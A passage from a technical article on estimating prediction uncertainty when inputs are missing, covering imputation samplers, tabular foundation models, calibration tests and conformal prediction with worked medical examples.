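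Disagreement among the networks also depends on how the modeller trains them. Heiss and colleagues note that training each network on a different random sample of the data increases it, and that settings such as the learning rate affect it. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, reports an experiment in which disagreement fell about a thousandfold while the true uncertainty stayed the same. By contrast, the predictor and the conditional distribution of the missing inputs determine the correct spread over completions, though a bad sampler will estimate it poorly.

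A modeller can combine the two approaches by running every completion through every network. With 100 completions and five networks, this gives 500 predictions. The variance across completions within each network, averaged over the networks, comes from the missing inputs. The variance of the five networks' mean predictions comes from the model. The calculation with 4 or 8 points for condition A used the same method with two versions of the predictor.

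### Epistemic or aleatoric

Much of the literature divides uncertainty into *aleatoric*, which comes from chance, and *epistemic*, which comes from a lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) equates epistemic uncertainty with the reducible part of the total and aleatoric with the irreducible part. Missing inputs fit neither description well. A patient's missing blood pressure could be measured, but no amount of training data from other patients will reveal it.

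Researchers have labelled much the same uncertainty in different ways. *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (2017) studies networks with an extra random input that nobody observes. It classes the resulting uncertainty as aleatoric but attributes it to "our lack of knowledge of the value of the latent variables". Gruber and colleagues note that the variance-of-predictions term in the law of total variance counts as aleatoric for a model without the missing input, but as epistemic for someone who has the full model in mind.

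Young proves that the usual definitions can conflict. In his example, a hidden coin toss determines every label in one region of the data, but all the training examples come from elsewhere and are unrelated to the coin. A single label from that region would reveal the toss, but more training data from elsewhere never would. Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on how the data are collected. In the A and B example, ten million more records of other patients would leave the spread at 3.84 points, but two tests on this patient would bring it to zero.

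Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it and aleatoric otherwise. By this definition, the uncertainty from a missing blood test is epistemic for a family doctor who can order the test and aleatoric for an anaesthetist whose patient is already unconscious, even if both have the same observed inputs and the same spread. The label can also change during a consultation. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, apply this argument to chatbots. If a user asks when a film came out without naming the country, the uncertainty is epistemic while the chatbot can ask a further question and becomes aleatoric once it stops asking.

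The practical reason to use the labels is that they help determine what to do next. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), an agent should ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous, and look up the answer or defer it when a fact is missing. But the paper classes task ambiguity as aleatoric, and therefore irreducible, even though a clarifying question can reduce it.

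The uncertainty that remains when every input is known may still be reduced by adding new inputs. Gruber and colleagues use the example of a die, whose result is pure chance to most people but would be predictable from exact measurements of its position and motion. Similarly, a third test might show that some patients with a 7% risk are in much greater danger than others. The 0.0442 of outcome variance in the A and B example is irreducible only for a predictor that uses no other inputs.

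Stating which inputs someone can still obtain is more informative. If a test exists for A but not for B, testing for A can remove 9 of the 14.76 units of variance in the predictions. The other 5.76 units, a standard deviation of 2.4 points, will remain whatever the test shows.

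## Where the random completions come from

The calculations with A and B assumed that the probabilities of the two conditions were known. In practice, a modeller has to estimate them from other people's records, and for an input such as blood pressure has to estimate a whole distribution. The *sampler* is the model that generates random values for the missing inputs. The spread of the predictions depends on whether the sampler uses the observed inputs and whether it preserves the relationships among the missing ones.

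### Conditional and joint draws

Suppose a prediction equals a single missing input. The missing input and an observed input each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If the observed input is x, the missing one has mean 0.9x and variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the correct standard deviation is √0.19, or about 0.44. A sampler that ignores the observed input draws from the *marginal* distribution, the distribution over all cases, and gives a standard deviation of 1. Its draws are also centred on 0 instead of 0.9x. If x is 2, the middle 95% of its draws lie between −1.96 and 1.96, when they should lie between 0.95 and 2.65.

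Marginal draws can also make the spread too small. If a disease affects 1% of the population but half of the people with a certain symptom, the standard deviation of the marginal draws is 0.1, while for a patient with the symptom it should be 0.5.

When the predictor combines missing inputs, the variance of its prediction can depend on the relationships among them. Suppose the prediction is the sum of two missing inputs, each with a variance of 1 given the observed inputs. If their correlation is ρ, the variance of the sum is 2 + 2ρ. Drawing the two inputs separately amounts to assuming ρ is zero.

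| Correlation of the missing inputs | Correct spread of the sum | Spread from independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.90 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| −0.8 | 0.63 | 1.41 |

A standard safety margin would not help, because whether the estimated spread is too large or too small depends on the predictor as well as the correlation. If the prediction were the difference between the two inputs, the correct spreads for correlations of 0.8 and −0.8 would be swapped.

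### Normal distributions and copulas

If all the inputs together follow a multivariate normal distribution, there is a formula for the correct draws. Let μ be the means of the inputs and Σ their covariances, with subscripts for the observed and missing parts. Given x_O, the missing inputs are normal with

mean = μ_M + Σ_MO Σ_OO⁻¹ (x_O − μ_O),

covariance = Σ_MM − Σ_MO Σ_OO⁻¹ Σ_OM.

The mean is the linear regression of the missing inputs on the observed ones. The covariance is the variation the regression leaves unexplained, including the correlations among the missing inputs. The covariance does not depend on the observed values, so this sampler would give a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old equally wide ranges of plausible blood pressures, around different averages.

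A common mistake is to fill in missing values with regression predictions and leave out the random variation. *A Practical Guide to Modern Imputation* (Näf, 2026) shows the effect on 5,000 simulated pairs of values, with about half the values of one variable missing. The predictions all fell on a straight line, and an analysis of the filled data estimated a slope of about 1.5 when the true slope was 1. Adding random residuals to the predictions gave an estimate of about 1.03. Nearest-neighbour imputation and the popular program missForest also predict missing values instead of drawing them at random, so using them as samplers would give almost no spread.

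The usual test of an imputation method favours this mistake. Researchers delete some known values, fill them in and measure the root mean squared error. In the example with correlation 0.9, filling in the conditional mean gives an error of 0.44, while a correct random draw gives 0.62, because the draw's own variation adds to the error. A method's rank on this test is therefore a poor guide to how well it samples.

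Few medical measurements are normally distributed. A *Gaussian copula* lets each input have its own distribution and uses the normal formula only for the relationships among them. Mühlemann and colleagues used one in their test of the SCORE2 heart-risk calculator. They fitted gamma distributions to blood pressure and total cholesterol, and log-normal distributions to HDL cholesterol and BMI. They then converted each value to the point at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution, drew the missing inputs from the conditional normal distribution on that scale, and converted the draws back. On the normal scale, −1, 0 and 1 correspond to HDL values of 1.27, 1.72 and 2.32 mmol/L, so the draws are skewed like the real measurements and never negative.

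The copula still assumes that correlations on the normal scale fully describe how the inputs are related, and Mühlemann and colleagues note that converting each input separately does not make this true. For example, the copula could not represent a measurement that is high in both the youngest and the oldest patients. More complex copulas did not significantly improve their risk estimates, though 359 women is a small sample for learning a complex relationship.

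### Chained equations

*Chained equations*, the method behind MICE, needs no formula for the joint distribution. *Multiple Imputation* (Murray, 2018) describes the steps. The computer first fills every gap with a plausible value. It then takes one incomplete variable at a time, fits a regression of that variable on all the others, and replaces its filled-in values with new random draws from the regression. It cycles through the variables until the results settle, then keeps the last set of values as one completion.

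The repetition is necessary because the first draws depend on the arbitrary starting values. For example, suppose the two missing inputs have correlation 0.8 and the second starts at its mean of 0. The computer draws the first input from a normal distribution with mean 0.8 times the second and variance 0.36, then draws the second from the first in the same way. The standard deviation of the sum is 1.24 after one round, 1.66 after two and 1.88 after five, and it approaches the correct value of 1.90 with further rounds.

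Näf objects to papers that treat MICE as a single method, since its results depend on the regression used inside it, such as linear regression with normal residuals or decision trees. Mühlemann and colleagues used *predictive mean matching*, which fills in a missing value by finding people with a similar predicted value and copying the actual measurement of one of them. Every draw is therefore a real measurement, but the sampler cannot produce a blood pressure higher than any in the data.

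The separate regressions in chained equations often do not correspond to any joint distribution, so the final draws can depend on the order of the variables. Murray describes this theoretical weakness as a trade-off for the method's flexibility.

### Autoencoders and diffusion models

A *variational autoencoder* is a pair of neural networks that represents each record by a few hidden numbers, called its *latent code*. The encoder turns the inputs into a distribution of plausible codes, and the decoder turns a code into a distribution for each input. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hossain and Milani, 2025) describes a version called MIWAE that accepts partial inputs. Its training uses only the observed entries, so incomplete records are still useful. To make a completion, MIWAE draws a code that suits the observed inputs and then draws the missing inputs from the decoder's distributions for that code.

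The missing inputs are correlated because they share a code. In the example with correlation 0.8, each input could be √0.8 times the code plus independent noise with variance 0.2. Drawing both the code and the noise gives the correct standard deviation of 1.90 for the sum. Drawing the code but using the decoder's averages without noise gives 1.79. Keeping the most plausible code and drawing only the noise gives 0.63, a third of the correct value.

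A *diffusion model* generates records by removing noise. Training adds noise to real records in many small steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to reverse the steps. *Inpainting* uses a model trained on complete records to fill in a partial one. It starts from noise and, at every step, resets the observed inputs to their known values, with that step's amount of noise added, while the network updates the rest. In the early steps the noise hides the known values, so the network begins to fill in the missing inputs almost independently of them, and the later steps may not fully correct this. Kim, Hong and Park (2026), in *TabMosaic*, point out that inpainting therefore only approximates the conditional distribution. During training, their diffusion model adds noise only to the missing inputs and keeps the observed ones intact, so it learns the conditional distribution directly.

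### Tabular foundation models

Most samplers need fitting to a table of similar cases. A *tabular foundation model* is a network that its developers train once, usually on millions of artificial tables. It can then predict the missing entries in a new table without further training. One example, TabPFN, approximates the distribution that a Bayesian calculation would give if the new table came from the same process as the artificial ones. Its uncertainty estimates therefore depend on how its developers designed the artificial tables, as *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains.

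Many of these models calculate a distribution for each missing entry but fill in a single number. MatrixFormer, the model in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026), divides the possible values into 5,000 intervals, estimates a probability for each and fills in the mean. Drawing from the intervals would restore the variation, but separate draws for two entries in the same row would be independent. A model that predicts one entry at a time can produce joint draws if each drawn value is treated as observed when drawing the next. This is exact if every predicted distribution is correct. With real networks, the joint distribution depends on the order in which the entries are drawn.

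Kim and colleagues compared several of these models on artificial tables for which they could calculate the correct joint distribution. Each table had 1,024 complete rows and four columns, each with three categories. They hid one to four entries in additional rows, drew 1,024 completions and measured how far the draws were from the correct distribution. Even perfect draws would differ from it a little by chance, so the results for two or more hidden entries are multiples of that minimum distance.

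| Sampler | Distance from the correct distribution |
|---|---|
| TabMosaic | 1.0–1.3 |
| TabICLv2, one entry at a time | 1.1–2.0 |
| TabPFN-3, one entry at a time | 3.3–5.7 |
| Correct distribution for each entry, drawn independently | 6.5–10.5 |
| LimiX, one entry at a time, then refilled | 8–22 |

LimiX had learned to predict hidden entries separately, and its joint draws were mostly no better than draws that ignored the relationships between entries. The models' standard imputation procedures return one value per entry and were even further from the correct distribution than independent draws. TabMosaic came close to the minimum without training on these tables, though four categorical columns are much simpler than a medical record.

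*One Table, Many Queries* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap across 56 datasets. Foundation models were strong at prediction and at filling in single numbers, but still needed to improve at faithful joint sampling. Among the methods that could both generate and classify records, those that generated the most realistic records tended to rank lower at classification. High predictive accuracy is therefore no evidence that a model samples well.

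### Uncertainty about the sampler

A modeller who estimates a correlation of 0.9 from data and treats it as exact ignores the possibility that it is really 0.85. Murray's remedy is to begin each completion by drawing a plausible set of parameters given the data, and then to draw the missing inputs given those parameters. A modeller can approximate this by refitting the sampler to a random resample of the records before each completion.

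With one observed input, the corrected variance of a draw should be about 1 + (1 + z²)/n times the residual variance, where n is the number of records and z is how many standard deviations the patient's observed input is from the average. For a patient 2 standard deviations from the average, the correction raises the standard deviation of the draws from 0.44 to 0.49 with 20 records, and by less than 1% with 359. The correction matters more in Rubin's original use of multiple imputation, because an error in the parameters shifts the filled-in values for many people in the same direction and does not average out.

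Large language models can also generate the draws. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the variation among a model's answers may not reflect the full uncertainty about a missing survey response, so the resulting intervals tend to be too narrow.

### When values are missing because of what they are

More records do not correct a sampler if the people with recorded values differ from those without them. Suppose that half of all patients have condition A, and that doctors, who can see signs of it, test 80% of the patients who have it but only 20% of those who do not. Then 80% of the tested patients have A, compared with 20% of the untested ones. A sampler fitted to the test results would draw A with probability 0.8 for an untested patient, when the correct probability is 0.2. If B is unaffected, the mean prediction is 6.6% instead of 3.0%. The spread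 is 3.39 percentage points with either probability, so it does not reveal the error.

Feitelberg, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *One Pipeline, Many Transformers*, measured this effect on point imputation. They removed values from 42 small tables in 11 different patterns and filled them in with TabImpute, a foundation model. Its error was 0.82 standard deviations when values were missing completely at random, 2.18 when the chance of being missing depended on the value itself, and 4.18 when readings outside a detectable range were missing. Training a version on artificial tables in which missingness depended on the value reduced the error for that pattern from 2.18 to 1.72, but raised the error for randomly missing values from 0.82 to 1.14. The retrained version is therefore useful only to someone who already knows why values are missing, which usually cannot be determined from the data.

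Kim and colleagues found that TabMosaic's error relative to filling in the mean or most common value was similar under all three of Rubin's mechanisms. But they removed values only from the test rows, so the model could still learn from the tables' original records. A clinic could approximate this by fitting its sampler to a study that measured every participant.

If no such study exists, the modeller can use several samplers with different assumptions. *Addressing missing data mechanism uncertainty using multiple-model multiple imputation* (2013) applies this approach to a clinical trial, where a medication's effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for moderate uncertainty about why data were missing. For an untested patient in the A and B example, samplers that give A a probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 produce mean predictions of 3.0%, 4.8% and 6.6%. Reporting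 all three gives the doctor more information than combining them into one spread.

### Exact calculation instead of sampling

For some predictors, the computer can calculate the mean and variance without random draws. The A and B predictor adds a separate number of points for each condition, and the conditions are independent. The mean is therefore 1 + 6 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.1 = 4.8, and the variance is 6² × 0.5 × 0.5 + 8² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 14.76. With twenty conditions, each sum needs twenty such terms instead of about a million completions.

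*On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions* (Khosravi, Choi and colleagues, 2019) extends this shortcut to a much larger class of models called *circuits*. It replaces the sampler with a network of sums and products that gives the probability of any combination of inputs. A product combines independent groups of inputs, and a sum mixes alternatives. The predictor is a second circuit that divides the inputs into the same groups. The computer can then break the average prediction into averages over smaller and smaller groups, down to single inputs. The same procedure gives the average of the squared prediction, and subtracting the square of the average prediction gives the variance. The computing time grows at most with the product of the two circuits' sizes.

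One demonstration used circuits trained on American health insurance data to compare women in two regions who smoke and have one child. Their predicted annual cost had a mean of $30,974 and a standard deviation of $11,229 in the southeast, against $27,250 and $7,717 in the southwest. The data included only four such women in the southeast and three in the southwest, too few for a direct estimate. On four regression datasets with missing inputs, the exact averages gave more accurate predictions than filling in the missing values with the mean, the median or MICE.

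This approach severely restricts both models. The inputs must be discrete, so the modeller has to divide continuous measurements such as blood pressure into bands. The two circuits must also group the inputs in the same way. Otherwise the problem is #P-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. These requirements rule out most existing risk calculators, unless someone rebuilds them as circuits.

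Even a shared grouping is not enough for classifiers, which convert a score to a probability with an S-shaped curve. The average of a curved function does not break up in the same way. Khosravi and colleagues prove that computing the exact average for a classifier is NP-hard even with a shared grouping, and they approximate it from the mean, variance and higher moments of the score. For the patient whose risk is equally likely to be 1% or 15%, the mean of the log-odds alone gave the earlier figure of 4%. Using the variance as well gives 7.7%, close to the correct 8%.

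These hardness results concern exact answers. If the computer can draw from the conditional distribution, 500 completions estimate the mean predicted probability with a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points for any predictor. Exact calculation removes this random error but still uses an estimated distribution of the inputs. A circuit fitted to the tested patients would therefore give the same wrong probability for condition A as a sampler would.

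## Whether the spread matches the errors

A wrong sampler can produce a spread that looks reasonable. Checking the spread requires cases whose missing inputs later become known, and complete records are the easiest source. The tester hides some inputs in each record, calculates the mean prediction and the spread from random completions, and then runs the predictor on the full record. The spread is *calibrated* if the full-input predictions differ from the mean predictions by as much as the spread implies.

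The error has to be measured against the full-input prediction, not the outcome. In the A and B example, the typical distance between the mean of 4.8% and the full-input risk is 3.84 percentage points, the same as the spread. The typical distance between 4.8% and the outcome, which is either 0 or 100%, is 21.4 points. A tester who used outcomes would wrongly conclude that the spread was more than five times too small.

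The hidden inputs should also follow the pattern in which inputs go missing in practice. If doctors order every test only for patients who look ill, complete records come mostly from ill patients, and a spread that matches the errors on those records may still be wrong for everyone else.

### Three tests

*Coverage* is the share of cases in which an interval contains the true value. A 90% interval for the full-input prediction should contain that prediction in 90% of cases, and a 50% interval in half of them. With 100 test cases, chance alone typically moves the measured coverage of a correct 90% interval by 3 percentage points, so a test of this size can detect only large errors in coverage.

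An interval with the right coverage can still be a poor guide. In the A and B example, the mean plus or minus 1.96 times the spread runs from −2.7% to 12.3%. This interval contains the risks of 1%, 7% and 9%, so its coverage is exactly 95%. But it includes impossible negative risks and misses the patients with a risk of 15%.

Weather forecasters routinely use the *spread-error test*, which compares the spread with the size of the errors. A weather service cannot observe the exact state of the atmosphere, so it runs its model from many slightly different starting states, much as a modeller runs a predictor on many completions. Forecasters later compare the average forecast with the observed weather to find its error. They group past forecasts by spread and check that the errors in each group are about as large as the spread. A single day's forecast is weak evidence, because its error can be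 almost zero even when a spread of 2 degrees is correct.

If the spread matches the errors, the average squared error should equal the average variance. For example, if the spread is 1 degree on half the days and 3 degrees on the others, the root-mean-square error should be √5, or about 2.24 degrees, rather than the average spread of 2 degrees. The mean of n runs also has sampling error, which multiplies the expected squared error by 1 + 1/n. With five runs, the root-mean-square error should therefore be about 10% larger than the spread.

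Weather forecasts also go wrong because the model is imperfect. Varying only the starting state leaves out this source of error, so the spread tends to be too small. Model error does not matter when the target is the prediction a fixed predictor would make with all its inputs.

For classifications, Burnett, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Missing Value Uncertainty*, propose the *missing value calibration error*. For each incomplete case, the method being tested states its confidence that the predicted class will stay the same once the missing inputs are known. The tester sorts the cases into bins by this confidence, reveals the inputs and counts how many predictions stayed the same:

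error = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |share of predictions unchanged − average stated confidence|.

Suppose that 60% of cases have an average confidence of 95% and 92% of their predictions stay the same, while the other 40% have an average confidence of 70% and 80% stay the same. The error is 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.058.

A method can have a low error and still fail to separate stable predictions from unstable ones. If 5% of all predictions change, assigning 95% confidence to every case gives an error of zero but does not help identify which cases need another measurement. The error also does not measure whether the predicted class is correct, so Burnett and colleagues recommend reporting it with accuracy and ordinary calibration.

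### A comparison of imputation methods

Most studies of imputation report only how close the filled-in values are to the true ones. In November 2025, Hossain and Milani also tested the uncertainty estimates. They took five complete numerical tables, ranging from 178 wines with 13 attributes to 20,640 housing records with 8, and removed values under each of Rubin's three missingness mechanisms. They compared six imputation methods.

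The researchers estimated uncertainty in three ways. The first, which worked for every method, was to run it five times with different random settings. The second was to train a neural network (GAIN, MIWAE or TabCSDI) once and take many random draws from it. The third used versions of GAIN and MIWAE that directly output a mean and a variance for each missing value. To measure calibration, they calculated intervals at levels from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and averaged the gap between the stated level and the actual coverage.

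The table gives the average absolute error with 30% of values missing completely at random. Errors are in units of each attribute's standard deviation, so filling in the mean would give an error of about 0.8 for a normally distributed attribute.

| Method | Wine | Energy | Housing | Biodegradation | Cancer | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICE | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.91 | Best overall |
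| MIWAE (autoencoder) | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.50 | Generally good |
| SoftImpute (a few shared factors) | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.61 | Worst |
| OT-Impute (matches distributions) | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.69 | Mixed |
| GAIN (generator and discriminator) | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.74 | Intervals too wide |
| TabCSDI (diffusion) | 1.05 | 0.96 | – | 0.91 | – | Good on wine, mixed on energy |

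Accurate methods were often badly calibrated. SoftImpute was among the more accurate methods on most tables, but it returns nearly the same estimate on every run. The small differences between runs come from its algorithm and don't reflect how uncertain the missing value is, so its intervals were far too narrow. MICE draws values at random and was the best calibrated, although it was less accurate than MIWAE on four of the five tables. Some of that gap may come from the accuracy measure, which favours averages over random draws. MIWAE did well on both accuracy and calibration but needed much more computing time than MICE.

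Accuracy and calibration both tended to be worse when values were missing not at random than when they were missing completely at random. Averaging over attributes can also hide calibration errors in opposite directions. On the energy table, TabCSDI was overconfident about attributes that were easy to fill in and underconfident about the hard ones.

These tests check one missing value at a time. A sampler that draws related inputs independently can pass them and still give the wrong spread for a prediction, so a test for a particular predictor has to run that predictor.

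### Face images with half the picture hidden

Burnett and colleagues ran such a test on photographs of celebrities. Three separate classifiers predicted whether the person had blond hair, was smiling, or wore glasses. The researchers hid the top or bottom half of each of 2,000 test images and checked how often the classification changed when the full image was used.

Their Monte Carlo method used a diffusion model to fill in the missing half several times, ran the classifier on each result and fitted a smooth distribution to the predictions. They compared it with a *direct estimator*, a network that produces the distribution of predictions from the incomplete image without filling it in. Training this network requires complete images. They ran a fixed classifier on the full image, hid part of the image, and adjusted the network so that its distribution gave the full-image prediction a high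 probability.

| Method | Seconds per image | Hair: calibration error | Hair: accuracy | Smiling: calibration error | Smiling: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average image in the gap, no spread | 0.5 | 0.078 | 89.4% | 0.263 | 70.5% |
| 1 diffusion sample, no spread | 182 | 0.052 | 92.1% | 0.136 | 84.1% |
| 3 diffusion samples | 547 | 0.021 | 92.4% | 0.056 | 85.6% |
| 30 diffusion samples | 5,465 | 0.006 | 93.2% | 0.016 | 86.4% |
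| Direct estimator | 0.9 | 0.029 | 93.0% | 0.071 | 77.1% |
| Direct estimator, recalibrated | 0.9 | 0.006 | 93.0% | 0.070 | 77.1% |

With a single sample and no spread, the method assigns every classification 100% confidence, so its error of 0.052 means that 5.2% of the hair classifications changed. Arbitrarily setting that sample's variance to half the maximum reduced the error to 0.033. The improvement to 0.006 with thirty samples therefore comes partly from having any spread at all and partly from having a better one.

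Thirty diffusion samples took an hour and a half per image. The direct estimator took less than a second and, after recalibration, had nearly the same error for hair colour. It did much worse on smiling, mostly because of the images with the mouth hidden, where its accuracy was 61%, compared with 81% for the diffusion samples. With the top half hidden, it was slightly more accurate than the diffusion method, but its calibration error was still higher, at 0.028 after recalibration compared with 0.013.

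The direct estimator was also less well calibrated than a very simple method on handwritten digits. The researchers divided each image into 16 squares and hid each square with probability one half. The simple method combined the same arbitrary rule for the variance with a classifier trained on partly hidden digits. Its calibration error was 0.003, compared with 0.035 for the direct estimator after recalibration. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, the direct estimator did better, with an error of 0.046 compared with 0.074 for the simple method.

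### When inputs go missing in a different way

The researchers also tested what happens when the inputs missing in use differ from those hidden in training. The data were images showing where units were in the strategy game StarCraft II, and the task was to identify which of five maps the players were using and whether the game was near its beginning or end. The researchers trained three direct estimators, each on images with squares hidden in a different way. The first kind of image had squares hidden at random, the second was more likely to hide squares containing units, and the third was more likely to hide empty squares. They tested each estimator on all three kinds.

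| Squares hidden in training | Error, random squares hidden | Error, mostly units hidden | Error, mostly empty squares hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.020 | 0.086 | 0.009 |
| Mostly units | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.026 |
| Mostly empty | 0.041 | 0.136 | 0.010 |

The worst mismatch more than doubled the calibration error, from 0.053 to 0.136, and lowered accuracy from 76% to 71%. Training on randomly hidden squares was a reasonable compromise, and Burnett and colleagues recommend it when nobody knows how inputs will go missing. But it still gave a calibration error of 0.086 when units were hidden, more than four times the error when random squares were hidden. A clinic that checks its spread by deleting test results at random could be misled in the same way if doctors omit tests for a reason.

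### Recalibrating with one constant

If the spread is consistently too large or too small, the simplest remedy is to multiply it by a constant chosen on separate validation cases. Burnett and colleagues do something similar. With two classes, the smooth distribution they fit has variance m(1 − m)/(a + 1), where m is the mean prediction and a is a *strength* that the method estimates for each case. Multiplying every a by the same constant changes the spread but not the mean. For hair colour, the best constant was 7.5, which would reduce the spread from 12 percentage points to 4.6 for an image with a mean of 20% and a strength of 10.

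An artificial test with two related inputs shows which faults this repairs. The researchers knew the correct sampler and deliberately spoiled it.

| Sampler | Calibration error | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Variances and covariance a quarter of the correct size | 0.049 | 0.009 |
| Variances and covariance four times the correct size | 0.077 | 0.008 |
| Correlation of 0.8 instead of 0.7 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
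| Mean filling, with nearly the maximum spread | 0.148 | 0.099 |

Multiplying the spread by one constant almost completely corrected the samplers whose draws varied too much or too little. It could not correct mean filling, which ignores the observed input and so centres the distribution in the wrong place. It also cannot help a method that gives no spread, because the spread stays at zero whatever the constant.

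Multiplying every spread by a constant also fails when the spread is too small for some cases and too large for others. Suppose half of the patients lack a blood pressure reading and have a stated spread of 1 point when it should be 2, while the other half lack a cholesterol reading and have a stated spread of 2 when it should be 1. The average variance is correct, so the stated spreads pass the spread-error test over all patients. If the errors are normally distributed, the 95% intervals cover 67% of the first half and almost all of the second. Multiplying every spread by 1.68 brings the average coverage to 95%, but coverage is then 90% for the first half and 100% for the second.

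In the face images, the best single constant for smiling reduced the calibration error from 0.036 to 0.028 when the top half was hidden, but raised it from 0.106 to 0.111 when the bottom half was hidden. A separate constant for each pattern of missing values would avoid this, but ten inputs have 1,024 such patterns, and most will have few or no validation cases.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a form of recalibration with a mathematical guarantee. In its simplest version, the modeller sets aside 99 cases with known outcomes and calculates how far each outcome is from its prediction. The 90th smallest of these distances becomes the margin on either side of every new prediction. If a new case comes from the same population, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being within the margin. This holds even for a poor predictor,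 whose larger errors produce wider intervals.

Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023) proved in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* that the guarantee still holds when the modeller fills in missing inputs first. It holds for almost any imputation method that treats all records alike, and under all three of Rubin's mechanisms. However, inputs must be missing in the same way in the cases set aside and the new cases, which was not true in the mismatched StarCraft tests.

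The intervals are usually for the outcome, so they include uncertainty that no further measurement would remove, and a wide interval is not evidence that the missing inputs matter. But the same ranking argument works for any quantity that is known for the cases set aside, so a modeller with complete records could hide some inputs and calculate margins for the full-input prediction instead.

The guarantee is an average over all patterns of missing inputs. Zaffran and colleagues give a formula for the shortest valid interval when the outcome is a linear function of normally distributed inputs plus noise. For 90% coverage, its length is

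2 × 1.64 × √(s² + σ²),

where s is the spread due to the missing inputs and σ² is the variance of the noise. The noise is the same for everyone, but s depends on which inputs are missing.

For example, let the outcome be x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ plus noise with variance 1. The inputs have variance 1 and pairwise correlations of 0.8, and each is missing with probability 0.2, independently of everything else. Intervals with a fixed length of 3.82 then cover the outcome 90% of the time on average, if each prediction is the best one for the observed inputs.

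| Missing inputs | Spread | Shortest 90% interval | Coverage with fixed length 3.82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.29 | 94% |
| x₁ | 0.54 | 3.73 | 91% |
| x₂ | 1.07 | 4.83 | 81% |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0.63 | 3.89 | 89% |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1.56 | 6.10 | 70% |
| All three | 2.10 | 7.64 | 59% |

The intervals are wider than necessary for patients with complete records, and for patients without x₁ and x₂ they miss the true value three times as often as they should. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) measured the same problem with ten simulated inputs. Imputation followed by conformal prediction had an average coverage of 90.6%, but only 61.8% for the worst pattern of missing inputs.

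Zaffran, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates*, trace part of the problem to imputation. A linear model that estimates the ends of an interval from records filled in once gives intervals of the same average length for every pattern of missing values, even when MICE fills them in. The filled-in record no longer shows which values are guesses. They recommend adding an extra input that marks the missing values. Keeping many completions of each record also preserves this information, since the spread across them depends on which values are missing.

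### A guarantee for every pattern

It would be better to guarantee 90% coverage for each pattern separately, but Zaffran and colleagues proved in 2024 that no method can do this usefully without assumptions about the data. Suppose that a pattern occurs once in 10,000 cases and the modeller has 1,000 records. There is a 90% chance that none of the records has this pattern, so that the data contain no evidence of how the outcome behaves in such cases and it might take any value. A method that guarantees 90% coverage however the outcome behaves must therefore return an infinitely long interval for this pattern at least 80% of the time, even if the outcome actually stays within a narrow range.

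If two assumptions hold, the modeller can take records with other patterns of missing inputs, hide the inputs that the new patient lacks, and use the records as if they had the new patient's pattern. The first assumption is that inputs are missing completely at random. The second is that missingness carries no further information about the outcome once all the inputs are known. Neither is enough alone; under only the first, for example, the outcome could still behave differently when an input is missing.

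Zaffran and colleagues developed two versions of this idea in 2023. For a patient without blood pressure and cholesterol readings, the *exact* version hides those two inputs in every calibration record and drops any record that lacks another input. This may leave too few records when there are many inputs. The *nested* version keeps every record. If a record also lacks smoking status, this version compares it with the new patient as though her smoking status were unknown too, which makes the intervals wider than they need to be.

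The methods appear to work in some situations that the proofs do not cover. In simulations with 16 settings where values were missing at random or not at random, the 2024 version kept its coverage for each pattern. It failed when missingness was informative about the outcome, unless the imputation was accurate enough. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) proves validity for each pattern only when values are missing completely at random, but in its simulations validity also held under the other mechanisms.

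Fan, Park and colleagues' method replaces the assumption with weights. It fills in the calibration records with random draws, hides the inputs that the new case is missing, and gives more weight to records that resemble real cases with that pattern. With exact weights, coverage is correct for every pattern under all three mechanisms. Exact weights require knowledge of a rare pattern that the data cannot supply, so this is consistent with the impossibility result. With estimated weights, coverage can fall short. In a test with 100 inputs, it was about 88% instead of the intended 90%. A variant that used the weights to select records reached 91%, with slightly shorter intervals than the nested version.

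Fan, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imputation*, guarantee coverage for patterns that occur in the calibration data and give only an approximate guarantee for the others. They applied the approximate version to predicting intensive-care patients' length of stay, with 300 inputs and 50 patterns of missing values. On average, coverage fell less than half a percentage point short of 90%. The patterns with coverage below 85% appeared fewer than two times on average among the 1,000 calibration cases. Before relying on the stated coverage, a clinic can therefore count how many past patients lacked the same inputs as the current one.

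### When fewer observed inputs mean wider intervals

Zaffran and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under the same two assumptions, uncertainty grows on average as more inputs go missing, provided that the larger set of missing inputs contains the smaller one. For other patterns, the number of missing inputs is not enough to tell which has more uncertainty. In the example with three inputs, a patient who lacks x₁ and x₃ needs a shorter interval than a patient who lacks only x₂.

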